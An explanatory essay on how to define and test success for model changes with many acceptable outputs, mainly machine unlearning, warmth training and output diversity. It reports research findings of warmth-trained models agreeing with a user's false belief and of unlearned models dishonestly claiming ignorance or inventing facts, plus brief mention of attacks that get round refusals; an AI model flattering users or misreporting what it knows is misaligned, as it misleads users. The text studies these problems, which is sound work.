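# Defining success for behaviour changes that have no single correct output

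## What does success mean when many responses would be acceptable?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and a trained change is a deliberate alteration of its behaviour through further training. Some trained changes are easy to check. A developer who trains a model to do long division can give it a thousand problems and compare its answers with the correct ones. Other changes allow many acceptable responses. A company may need its model to forget a person who has asked to be forgotten, or want it to sound friendlier or to refuse dangerous requests without preaching. Someone therefore has to decide what will count as success, preferably before training starts.

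### Three changes

The first example is forgetting, which researchers call machine unlearning. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a standard test for forgetting methods, starts from a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. Suppose this person is called Ines Halloran and the article described her as a piano tuner. If a user asks what Halloran does for a living, the changed model could acceptably reply that it knows of nobody by that name, ask which Ines Halloran the user means, or admit that it has no reliable information and suggest a search. It would not be acceptable for the model to reply that she tunes pianos.

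Refusals are another example. Suppose an assistant already declines to explain how to get into a neighbour's locked flat, but adds a paragraph about why burglary is wrong, and its developer wants to remove the lecture. The assistant could simply say "I can't help with getting into someone else's home", or it could decline and add that the police can check on a neighbour who has stopped answering the door. Either reply would be acceptable, but a reply that explained how to pick the lock would not be, even if it were courteous.

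The last example is warmth, which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. They made five models warmer by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a fairly small set of examples. In one of their illustrations, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. A warm model might sympathise and then explain that the Earth is a sphere, or correct the mistake in a friendly line and ask what has been going wrong. The unacceptable reply in their illustration offers sympathy and then says, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

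### Why comparison with a reference answer fails

The obvious way to score such responses is to write a reference answer and measure how closely the model's response matches it. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and converts its length into a score between 0 and 1. When testing whether a model has forgotten something, the reference is the answer it should no longer give, so a low score is meant to indicate success.

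*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly word-overlap scores can mislead. The researchers trained a small model to forget some of the invented authors in TOFU. One training method left the model answering a question by repeating the word "always", which earned a ROUGE-L of 0.00, a perfect score for forgetting. Another question's original answer said that an author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After training with a different method, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The score fell from 1.00 to 0.20 because the two sentences share only three words in order, but those words ("writes", "in" and "English") are enough to state the fact the model was supposed to forget.

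The measure also errs in the other direction. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) gives examples in which a model has lost the fact but keeps the sentence pattern of the old answer, and so scores as if it had forgotten nothing. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) compared ROUGE-L with human judgements on 360 queries and found poor agreement. The measure works no better for the other two running examples. A warmer reply and an insulting one can both differ greatly from the assistant's old wording, so that difference cannot show that the assistant has become warmer.

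Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, tried using many reference answers per question. They took 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and used all the direct human replies to each, typically fourteen, as references. They scored five small models with a range of measures, then set a floor by scoring the same answers paired with the wrong questions. BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning, gave the models 85 to 87 per cent, only one to three points above the floor. Another measure, the cosine similarity of whole-text representations, separated real pairings from mismatched ones by about two standard deviations, but its scores for the five models were within a tenth of a standard deviation of each other. Krishnappa and colleagues blame the measures. Part of the explanation may be that the models were about equally good, since three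 language models acting as judges could barely separate them either. Even so, a score that mostly reflects whether an answer is on topic is poorly suited to detecting a change of tone.

### One response and the distribution behind it

A single response is also a thin basis for judging a model, because the same prompt can produce a different response next time. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This drawing is called sampling. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

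P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If the four words of "She writes in English" have probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 when the model reaches them, the sentence has probability 0.216, and the model will begin its reply with it about one time in five. The output distribution is the set of these probabilities for every possible response to the prompt. There are far too many possible responses to list, but anyone who can query the model can sample from the distribution.

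Checking only a few samples can mislead. Suppose the model should have forgotten Halloran's profession but names it in one response out of a hundred. Ten samples have a less than 10 per cent chance of catching the leak, a hundred have about a 63 per cent chance, and about three hundred are needed for a 95 per cent chance. Always taking the most likely token does not help, because it shows only one of the responses the model might have given.

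### Three kinds of requirement

Some requirements, such as "no insults" or "never state Halloran's profession", apply to each response separately. A single response that violates one is enough to show that the model breaks the rule.

No single joke can violate the requirement "not always the same joke". For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes by repeatedly asking the ChatGPT of early 2023 for a joke, using ten wordings. Over 90 per cent of the responses were the same 25 jokes, and four of those made up about half of the total. The most common was about the scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. That joke is acceptable, and a judge reading it once would pass it, because the fault is how often ChatGPT repeated it and a few others.

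That version of ChatGPT is long gone, but the fault is a common side effect of training. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirmed across several model families that fine-tuning on example responses narrows the range of a model's outputs. Training by reward can also narrow it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes models that settle on a small set of high-scoring outputs, and points out that no measure of individual outputs can reveal this, because each output is good. Detecting it requires a measure computed over many responses. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) proposes measuring the share of human responses to a prompt that are close to at least one of the model's sampled responses. A model that tells only the scarecrow joke would score close to zero, even if it told the joke well.

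Other requirements concern how responses to different prompts relate. The standard example is "the same help whatever the user's name". If a user called Omar gets a short, adequate answer and Emma gets a long, careful one to the same question, the problem is visible only when the two answers are seen together. Because responses are sampled, Emma would also get different answers if she asked twice, so the rule has to compare something steadier than wording, such as how often each user gets what they asked for.

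A model can meet any two of these requirements and fail the third. In a hypothetical example, Emma and Omar each ask three models for a joke many times, and each model is equally likely to give any response in its stock.

| Model | Replies to Emma | Replies to Omar | No insults | No reply used more than a fifth of the time | Same help for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The scarecrow joke, every time | The scarecrow joke, every time | Met | Failed | Met |
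| B | One of twenty clean jokes | One of twenty polite excuses for not telling a joke | Met | Met | Failed |
| C | One of twenty jokes, one of which is an insult | The same twenty | Failed | Met | Met |

The warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues are a real case of a failed relation, because a user's mood should not affect whether a model answers a medical question correctly. On questions with no personal remarks added, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models widened by about four and a half points, to 11.9. A test with only neutrally worded questions would have detected some of the increase in errors but not its dependence on the user's mood.

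### What a definition of success must fix

"Make it warmer" is too vague a goal to test, because people can disagree about whether a model has met it. To make it testable, a developer has to specify the intended change, what must stay the same, which prompts the definition of success covers, and the tolerance, meaning the largest difference from the standard that still counts as success.

Forgetting Halloran could mean that the model never states her profession, or that it behaves as though it had never read the article. A model might do the first without the second. Cooper, Choquette Choo and colleagues argue in *Relearning what success means for machine unlearning* that specifying what a model should forget clarifies both the goal and how to verify it.

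The warmth study is most instructive about what must stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues built their training examples by rewriting real chatbot responses in a warmer style while aiming to keep the content. The models' warmth scores rose as intended, and human raters agreed that the outputs were warmer. The models also did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who defined success as "warmer, with no loss on the usual tests" would have declared success for four models out of five. But the rise in errors appeared on four other sets of questions, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

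The choice of prompts can also reverse a verdict, such as whether a model is repetitive. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found that the models often repeat themselves on common forms and topics but approach human diversity when the prompt is unusual.

The test also needs a tolerance. This can hardly be zero if the test relies on samples, because two batches from the same model will differ a little by chance. Beyond that, the tolerance is a judgement about how much harm the change is worth. If up to ten extra wrong answers in a hundred had been considered acceptable in exchange for warmth, the average warm model would have passed on plain questions and failed with sad users. Ten points would be far too generous for medical advice, but might be tolerable for a chatbot that recommends films.

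### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty long before chatbots existed. A test runs a program on some input and checks whether the output is correct. Since 1978, testers have called whatever determines correctness a test oracle. For many programs, such as a simulation written because nobody could work out the result by hand, nobody knows the right output in advance. How to test such programs is called the oracle problem, and Barr, Harman and colleagues survey it at length in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*.

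Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. ROUGE-L, used as an oracle for forgetting, is neither, because it accepts a response that only repeats the word "always" and rejects one that has lost the fact but kept the sentence pattern. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle cannot in general be both, so a tester usually has to choose which mistakes to tolerate.

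Language models make the problem worse because their outputs are open-ended, one input has several valid responses, small differences in context matter a great deal, and the same input can give different outputs (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). Human labellers may not even agree on what counts as correct.

Researchers have four main ways to define success without an answer key. One is to find or build a reference model whose behaviour is right by construction, such as a model that never saw the article about Halloran, and to require the changed model to behave like it. Another is a distributional test, which draws many responses from two models and uses statistics to decide whether their output distributions differ. A third is a rubric, a written list of criteria for an acceptable response. A judge, more often another language model than a person, checks responses against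 it. The fourth is a behavioural invariant, a relation that must hold between a model's responses to related prompts, whatever those responses are. This idea comes from a software technique called metamorphic testing. The four overlap in practice. For instance, checking that a model behaves like the reference model requires a way to compare the two models' outputs, which is often a distributional test.

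## What should a model say after it has forgotten something?

Suppose a developer has trained a model to forget Ines Halloran, and a user asks it what she does for a living. The developer might want the model to answer as it would have if it had never seen the article about her. The developer might instead want it to admit ignorance, refuse to discuss her, or give a generic or invented answer. Some developers might accept any response, as long as the model scores lower than before on questions about her. The choice of target affects what Halloran, the developer and the user can each expect from the model.

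| Target | Possible reply | For Halloran | For the developer | For the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as if the article had never been in the training data | Whatever such a model would say, including a wrong guess | The article loses its influence, but other sources may still give her away | A clear standard, at the cost of training a second model | No promise of accuracy |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know who that is." | Silence, if it survives further questions | A simple behaviour to train and test | A truthful answer, if the knowledge has really gone |
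| Refusal | "I can't discuss Ines Halloran." | Silence, with a hint that there is something to hide | Control over disclosure | A clear reply but no information |
| Generic or invented answer | "She is a British actor." | Her profession stays hidden, but a falsehood may spread | A fluent model with no visible gap | Misinformation |
| Lower test score | Anything unlike the old answer | Very little | A number to report | Nothing in particular |

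A refusal can hint that the model once knew something, and that hint can matter. If the model declines to discuss Halloran but says it doesn't know anyone with a made-up name, anyone who tries both names can tell that it once learned something about her. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a test of forgetting methods, counts any sign that a model was once trained on the data as a failure. It gives the example of a patient's records in a diagnostic model, where evidence that the model was trained on the records would link the patient to the disease.

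One of the first attempts to make a language model forget aimed at the generic answer. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove the Harry Potter books from a small version of Llama 2, a model from Meta. At each point in the books they asked what a model that had never read them would have predicted next. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions in two ways. First, they trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the books and noted which tokens gained. If v is the list of scores that a model gives to the possible next tokens, their estimate was

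v(generic) = v(original) − α × max(0, v(further trained) − v(original))

with α set to 5, so that a token which gained from the extra training lost heavily in the estimate. Second, they swapped about 1,500 distinctive terms for ordinary ones, turning Hogwarts into "Mystic Academy" and Quidditch into "Skyball", and recorded what the original model predicted for the altered text. They then combined the two estimates and fine-tuned the model to make those predictions when it read the real text.

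The changed model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and gave him a talking cat and a dragon as best friends. Its score on the researchers' measure of familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its scores on general tests fell by less than three points. They found a few leaks, such as Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools, and warned that the method might also erase what the model had learned about the books from Wikipedia. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a follow-up, reports that removing Harry Potter is harder than the researchers had claimed. Invented details about a fictional wizard are harmless, but similar details about Halloran would be false statements about a living person, and she might prefer that the model tell the truth.

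A lower score is the weakest evidence of success, because almost anything can produce one. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) describes prompts and filters that leave the model unchanged but perform about as well as methods that retrain it. One reply that the paper lists as correct forgetting responds to a prompt about Hermione Granger's time-travel device with "I'm afraid I've never heard of such a thing, Hermione," and includes stage directions for innocent blinking and nervous giggling.

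### Deleting data or controlling answers

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting a specified data set. The developer names a forget set, the exact training data whose influence must be removed, and the rest of the data is the retain set. The developer succeeds if the changed model behaves approximately like a retrained model, one trained only on the retain set.

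Yoon and colleagues have separate names for the other aims. Suppression makes particular answers less likely, and obfuscation scrambles a model's internal representations until it becomes unreliable on a topic. Editing replaces one association with another. Yoon and colleagues classify Eldan and Russinovich's work as editing, although those two described their goal as imitating a retrained model. Refusal means training a model to say "I don't know", and inference-time interventions put prompts and filters around an unchanged model.

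Deletion differs from other kinds of forgetting in how disputed cases are settled. If a developer has named a forget set, they can in principle find out what the model may still know by retraining it without that data. Without a forget set, somebody has to choose. For example, they must decide whether a model that has forgotten that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. "Forget Stephen King" could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or the films that other people made of them. In *RWKU*, a test of whether models can forget 200 famous people, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) sensibly decided that the model should no longer know who wrote *The Shining* but should still know who played Jack Torrance in the film.

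The data-based definition can also require removing more than people expect. Suppose a developer trains their own model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and it gets better at mathematics in general. Later the developer has to unlearn that data. If the model only refused the original problems, it would pass a test made of those problems and keep its new skill. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for a skill that comes from the forget set but extends beyond its examples. Under their definition, the skill must be removed if a retrained model would lack it. Deliberately keeping the skill may be useful, but it means the developer has not unlearned the data.

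The argument for a wider meaning of "forgetting" is that many good reasons to make a model forget don't involve a specific data set. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want models to lose knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Developers usually train models to refuse such requests, but attackers can often get round a refusal. If the model no longer has the knowledge, attackers who get round the refusal learn nothing useful. Nobody can list every document that taught a model virology, and the developer has no reason to care which ones did. Because the same knowledge helps defenders, Li and colleagues suggest that developers could still offer the unrestricted model to approved researchers.

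Yoon and colleagues accept that these aims are legitimate, and that it is often enough for the model not to answer when disclosure is the only danger. They object to papers that claim deletion but report only that the model stopped answering. They would keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term, with qualifiers such as "data" and "behaviour", if each qualifier came with matching evidence.

That compromise seems reasonable, partly because deletion would not always give people what they want. If the retain set contains another website's copy of the article about Halloran, a retrained model could still name her profession, and a changed model that did the same would count as a success. Halloran would prefer a policy that chatbots not answer questions about her at all.

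### Forgetting more than the listed data

In copyright and safety cases, the opposite worry is that a model will forget the listed text but keep what it derived from that text. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, call the broader aim of removing both knowledge-level forgetting. They suggest that someone who wants a model to forget a novel may also expect it to get worse at fan fiction based on that novel.

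To see whether existing measures would detect this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on twelve fantasy novels and their fan fiction, then trained it to forget one of the novels. The further a sentence of fan fiction was from the novel in the model's internal representations, the more likely the measure was to classify it as remembered. This is weak evidence by itself, because the model had been trained directly on the fan fiction and had not been trained to forget it.

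In their main experiment, Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by testing new sentences. A program selected sentences that looked unlike the forget set but became more likely after training on it. The researchers applied seven common measures to 18 changed models and compared the scores for these sentences with the scores for the forget set. The averages differed by more than half a standard deviation in 61 per cent of the 126 comparisons, usually because the new sentences seemed less thoroughly forgotten. The gap appeared in 38 of the 42 comparisons for the novel, but in only 17 of 42 for a collection of toxic comments. Because the researchers chose sentences that would be hard for the measures and did not check them against a retrained model, the gap does not show how much knowledge remains. It is still a good reason not to certify that a model has forgotten the underlying knowledge after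 testing only the listed text.

Adding more text to a forget request is a risky way to fill gaps in it. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that an incomplete request leaves memorised data behind, but that a request padded with text the model never saw severely damages the model's other abilities, with most of the damage coming from the padding.

### What three tests count as success

MUSE, RWKU and WMDP all describe themselves as tests of unlearning, but a developer could pass one without coming close to passing another.

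| Test | What the model should forget | Main signs of success |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | A specified set of news articles or books | Little overlap with the old text and answers, no detectable trace of training, other knowledge intact |
| RWKU | Facts about a famous person | Little overlap with the old answers, even under attack, with neighbouring facts intact |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security | Multiple-choice accuracy close to guessing, with general knowledge intact |

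In MUSE, Shi and colleagues define success by what two parties want. The data's owner wants the model to stop reproducing the text, stop answering questions about it and show no sign of having trained on it. The developer wants the model to stay useful, even after large removal requests or several in a row. The researchers added the texts by fine-tuning, so they could also retrain models without them for comparison. They use the retrained models as the reference when checking for signs of training, but for questions about the forgotten text they treat a lower ROUGE-L score as better.

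Their own results show why that is a mistake if the aim is deletion. On a scale of 0 to 100, the original model scored 63.9 on questions about the forgotten news articles, and the retrained model still scored 33.1. For the books, the figures were 59.4 and 28.9. A retrained model can score points by guessing or by using some of the same words by chance. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forgotten text less likely, scored 0 on both sets, but it also scored 0 on questions about the material it should have kept.

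Jin and colleagues provide no forget set and no retrained model, because real developers often cannot find every document that mentions a famous person. They ask the model direct questions, give it sentences with missing words to fill in, and try nine kinds of attack, such as asking in another language or describing the person and asking for the name. After Llama 3 was trained to say "I do not know the answer", its score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7, so most of the facts could still be retrieved. Training on invented facts about the person had the side effect of lowering the score on a general test of factual knowledge from 53.5 to 25.8. Prompting an unchanged model to behave as if it had forgotten gave the lowest score on direct questions, 1.9.

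Even the harder questions in RWKU may miss knowledge remaining in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested a Qwen reasoning model after training it to forget named people, including Elon Musk. Direct recall fell sharply, but the model still identified its target by association with 58 to 69 per cent accuracy, and its reasoning revealed the target in more than 89 per cent of cases.

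WMDP uses multiple-choice questions about subjects close to the dangerous ones, because a public list of dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. Each question has four options, so *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) sets the ideal score at about 25 per cent, with general knowledge unchanged. A score far below 25 per cent would be suspicious, because a model has to know the right answer to avoid it so reliably. In the same paper, two methods brought scores close to 25 per cent but also removed much of the general knowledge, and the paper concludes that low accuracy alone is not enough evidence of selective forgetting.

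### Honest forgetting

None of these tests requires the model to tell the user that it no longer knows. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of honest forgetting: the model must really lose the target knowledge, admit its ignorance consistently, and keep its abilities and honesty on everything else. Under this definition, a model is dishonest if it confidently restates the forgotten fact or invents a substitute. It is also dishonest if it claims ignorance but drops the claim when the user rephrases the question or mildly presses the point.

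They tested nine methods on the biology questions from WMDP, using Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters, and for some methods Llama 3. None met the standard. One method trains the model to say "I don't know", three scramble its internal representations of the forgotten material, and five lower the probability of the old answers.

The scrambling methods removed knowledge well and did little damage elsewhere, but the models then made things up. Vioxx is a painkiller that left the market because of severe cardiovascular risks. After a scrambling method called RMU removed this knowledge, the model gave a made-up description of the drug that could be more dangerous to a patient than the original answer. After RMU, Zephyr admitted ignorance on only 1.4 per cent of questions about what it had forgotten, slightly less often than before.

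Training the model to say "I don't know" produced the opposite fault, because the model kept the knowledge and learned to withhold some of it. Llama 3 said it didn't know on 15 per cent of questions, up from 6 per cent, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice version stayed at about 71 per cent.

The methods that push down old answers seemed to do better when Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option. After training with NPO, one of these methods, Llama 3 chose that option 71 per cent of the time. But it chose the last option just as often when the researchers replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California", so it was picking the option for its position, not its content. When they shuffled the options, NPO's rate for "I don't know" was 19 per cent, about the same as random guessing.

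"I don't know" answers were also fragile. After each one, the researchers asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" A Zephyr model that had gone through RMU and then learned to say "I don't know" did so on 63 per cent of questions, but kept that answer after the follow-up on only 26 per cent. The researchers' own method, ReVa, moves the model's internal representations towards the state in which it admits ignorance. With ReVa, the rate was 61 per cent at first and 45 per cent after the follow-up, and in a longer test it fell from 64 to 25 per cent over five rounds. The exact figures deserve some caution because a bare "No" to the follow-up question is ambiguous. The study also covers only one subject and two small models.

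Honest forgetting can also conflict with deletion. A model that had never read about Vioxx might also invent a description of it, and a changed model that did the same would match it. Yoon and colleagues accept this because removing information can leave a model guessing, and their definition doesn't guarantee true answers. Gu and colleagues would fail the same model. A retrained model might guess that Halloran is a teacher, so a developer who wants a chatbot to admit that it knows nothing about her has to make that a separate requirement.

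## Can a model that never saw the data serve as the standard?

To delete the article about Ines Halloran in the strict sense, a developer has to make the model behave like one trained without it. Training starts from random weights, the numbers that determine what a model does, and uses the training examples in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Retraining on the same data with different seeds produces different models, so one might respond that it has no information about Halloran while another might respond with a guess that she teaches. Neither model is more correct than the other, so the standard is the population of models that retraining could produce, each with its own probability.

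### Exact and approximate forgetting

A forgetting method is exact if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models retrained without the data. Someone given a model could then only guess which of the two procedures had produced it. For neural networks, the only known way to forget exactly is to retrain at least part of the model, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a competition between forgetting methods.

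Most methods aim for an approximate version, an early form of which appears in *Descent-to-Delete* (2020). Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, write it as two inequalities:

P(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(changed model is in R) + δ

P(changed model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in R) + δ

R is a set of possible models, and e is about 2.718. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. The inequalities must hold for every R, training set and forget set. If ε and δ are both zero, forgetting is exact.

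Let R be the set of models that name Halloran's profession at least one time in ten, and suppose that 2 per cent of retraining runs produce such a model because another website mentions her pianos. With ε = 0.1 (so e^ε is about 1.105) and δ = 0.01, the forgetting method may produce a model in R with probability at most 1.105 × 0.02 + 0.01, or about 3.2 per cent. The first inequality also sets a minimum of (0.02 − 0.01) / 1.105, or about 0.9 per cent. The minimum matters because an unusual failure to name her profession, like a refusal to answer, can be a clue that there was something to forget.

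In practice δ should be much smaller than 0.01. A method that retrained properly 99 times in 100, and otherwise returned the original model, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

Triantafillou and colleagues describe the goal as removing only the knowledge gained from training on the forget set. If models trained on the article name Halloran's profession 90 per cent of the time and models trained without it do so 3 per cent of the time, successful forgetting removes the 87 percentage points that the article contributed and leaves the rate at 3 per cent.

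### How much retrained models differ

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparing the changed model's weights with those of a retrained model works badly. Nobody knows how small the distance should be. Two networks can also compute the same function with very different weights, because swapping two internal units along with their connections doesn't affect the output. Changing only the random seed can also move the weights a long way. Comparing whole distributions of models would deal with the randomness, but it requires many retrained models and many changed ones, and Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4 once cost over $100 million. Researchers therefore tend to compare outputs instead, using small models.

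Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, could train several models for comparison because they used image classifiers. They trained ten without any pictures of aeroplanes and scored how similarly pairs of them represented the same pictures internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pairs scored about 0.91 to 0.94 for the kinds of picture they had trained on, but only 0.78 to 0.84 for aeroplanes. The retrained models disagreed most about the material left out of training, which is where a developer needs the standard to be clear. A developer who used a single retrained model as the standard could fail a changed model for a difference that a second retrained model would also have shown.

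### Why training order matters

Many methods for language models rely on gradients from the forget set alone, because going back over the rest of the data takes a lot of computation. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the model's error on some examples fastest. Gradient ascent moves the weights in this direction, whereas ordinary training moves them in the opposite one.

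In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that such methods cannot reliably match a retrained model if the original was trained in several stages, as chatbots normally are. Their criterion, retrain equivalence, requires that the squared distance between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions, averaged over a set of test inputs, not exceed a chosen tolerance.

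They prove their result for linear regression, in which a model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. The model has more weights than it needs, so many settings fit the data. It trains in two stages, on data sets A and B, and each stage minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ(previous)‖²

where θ is the list of weights, X holds the inputs and y the correct answers. The first term is the model's error on the current data. The second pulls the weights back towards where the previous stage left them, with strength μ. Training on A and then B gives slightly different weights from training on B and then A, although the data are the same.

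Both models then go through gradient ascent on the same k forget examples, with inputs X_U and answers y_U. With step size η, each step is

θ(new) = θ + (2η/k) X_Uᵀ(X_U θ − y_U)

Subtracting one model's step from the other's cancels y_U and leaves

gap(new) = (I + M) × gap, where M = (2η/k) X_Uᵀ X_U

The I term preserves the existing gap between the two sets of weights. M widens it in every direction that affects predictions on the forget examples, so the gap in those directions grows by at least a constant factor at each step, while the rest doesn't change. Yu and colleagues show that the initial gap almost certainly includes some of those directions. The gap grows because gradient ascent enlarges the errors a model already makes, and the two models start with different errors.

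For a forget example whose correct answer is 10, one model might answer 10.2 and the other 10.3, and each step might increase each model's error by 10%. If a retrained model would answer 12, the first model reaches that answer after about 24 steps, when the second is at nearly 13. The second reaches it after 20 steps, when the first is still at 11.3. After 50 steps they answer 33.5 and 45.2. No single number of steps suits both models, and a method cannot distinguish between them without information about the order of training.

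At most one of the two can therefore stay close to a given retrained model. If both were within the tolerance, the average squared distance between them would be at most four times the tolerance, and a gap that grows exponentially eventually exceeds that limit.

The argument assumes a single retrained model for both training orders, but a developer who retrained would probably repeat the original order, which would give each model its own standard. A weaker form of the result still holds. The two standards stay a fixed distance apart while the changed models separate without limit, so at least one changed model must fail to match its standard, though perhaps only after many more steps. Long runs of gradient ascent wreck a model anyway, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer would want to know what happens in the first few steps.

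### What happened in language models

To find out, they fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on four sets of data: general instructions, facts about fictional authors from TOFU, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three sets always came in that order, and the refusals came first, second, third or last. This gave four versions of each model, all trained on the same data. They then trained each version to forget the refusals, using gradient ascent, NPO or a variant called SimNPO. Unlike gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO make smaller updates as the unwanted answers become less likely.

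The table shows some results for gradient ascent. The forgetting score is the fall in the average log probability of "Sorry, I can not assist you" and twenty similar phrases, so a higher score means more forgetting. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the last two columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| When the model learned the refusals | Forgetting, Llama 8B | Forgetting, Llama 13B | Forgetting, Qwen 14B | GSM8K, Llama 13B | GSM8K, Qwen 14B |
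|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.85 | 0.48 | 0.12 | +12.1 | +5.9 |
| Second | 7.20 | 0.33 | 1.37 | +19.3 | −7.5 |
| Third | 8.22 | 0.62 | 2.70 | +18.7 | −22.5 |
| Last | 2.92 | 0.15 | −0.86 | +36.2 | +0.7 |

The change in accuracy varied across the four orders by 24 points for Llama 13B and 28 points for Qwen 14B. The spread was also over 20 points for both models with NPO and SimNPO, reaching 44 for Qwen 14B with SimNPO. All the Llama 13B versions got better at mathematics, possibly because they had been refusing ordinary questions too. If so, part of the spread reflects how much accuracy each version had to regain.

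Forgetting was slowest when the refusals were learned last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In the version of Qwen 14B that learned the refusals last, gradient ascent even made refusals slightly more likely. Differences in starting behaviour do not fully explain this pattern, because some versions of the two smaller Llama models began with nearly identical predictions and still diverged.

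Training order also affected how deeply a model forgot. For each of 40 prompts, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two phrasings of an unsafe answer and one refusal, in all six possible orders. They then made it forget one of the unsafe phrasings. Only that phrasing became less likely in four of the orders, while the other unsafe phrasing also became less likely in the remaining two. A developer who tested only the targeted phrasing would have seen success in all six cases.

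The researchers did not retrain any models without the data for comparison, which is an important gap. Their experiments show that the same method can produce very different results on models trained on the same data, but not how far any of those results is from the standard. Cost also limited the repeats to four random seeds for the smallest Qwen model, and the results for each training order grew more variable as forgetting went on.

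### Is the definition at fault?

Yu and colleagues call their result an "impossibility triangle": no forgetting method can use only forget-set gradients, work without knowing the order of training, and guarantee retrain equivalence all at once. They conclude that retrain equivalence is the wrong target for methods of this kind and suggest rethinking the definition where nobody can recover a model's training history. Their result does not cover methods that use the retain set, training designed with later deletion in mind, or certified procedures, which offer a mathematical guarantee but need more access.

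A newer result suggests more clearly that the problem lies with the methods, and it doesn't depend on staged training. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. One of its examples is a learner that looks at positive examples on a number line and remembers only the leftmost. Suppose one training set has positive examples at 3, 4 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. Both produce the same model, the number 3. If the example at 3 is deleted, retraining gives 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. The forgetting method receives the same model and the same request both times, so it cannot match retraining in both cases.

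Training discards information needed to reproduce a model that never saw the deleted data. Radić and colleagues calculate how much information a closely related learner would have to keep. If it trains on n examples from a range of N possible values, its model normally stores about log(N/n) bits of information about the data. To support the deletion of up to m examples, the model would need to store at least on the order of m times as much. A model that stored its whole training set could handle any deletion request, but it would protect privacy poorly.

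Developers can meet the definition if they plan for it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes SISA, a scheme that splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To delete data, developers retrain only the model that used it. Hayes and colleagues warn that each model needs enough data to be accurate, and that requests scattered across many parts can take as much computation as full retraining. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) describes a method for search systems that trains a core on the retain set alone and learns from the removable data in a separate step. The core is then exactly what a training run without that step would have produced. But someone must decide in advance which data may need to be removed.

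Forget-set gradients can also be part of a sound method. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) uses them to satisfy the (ε, δ) definition for strongly convex problems, in which the error has a single lowest point and training moves towards it from any starting point. Neural networks do not have this property.

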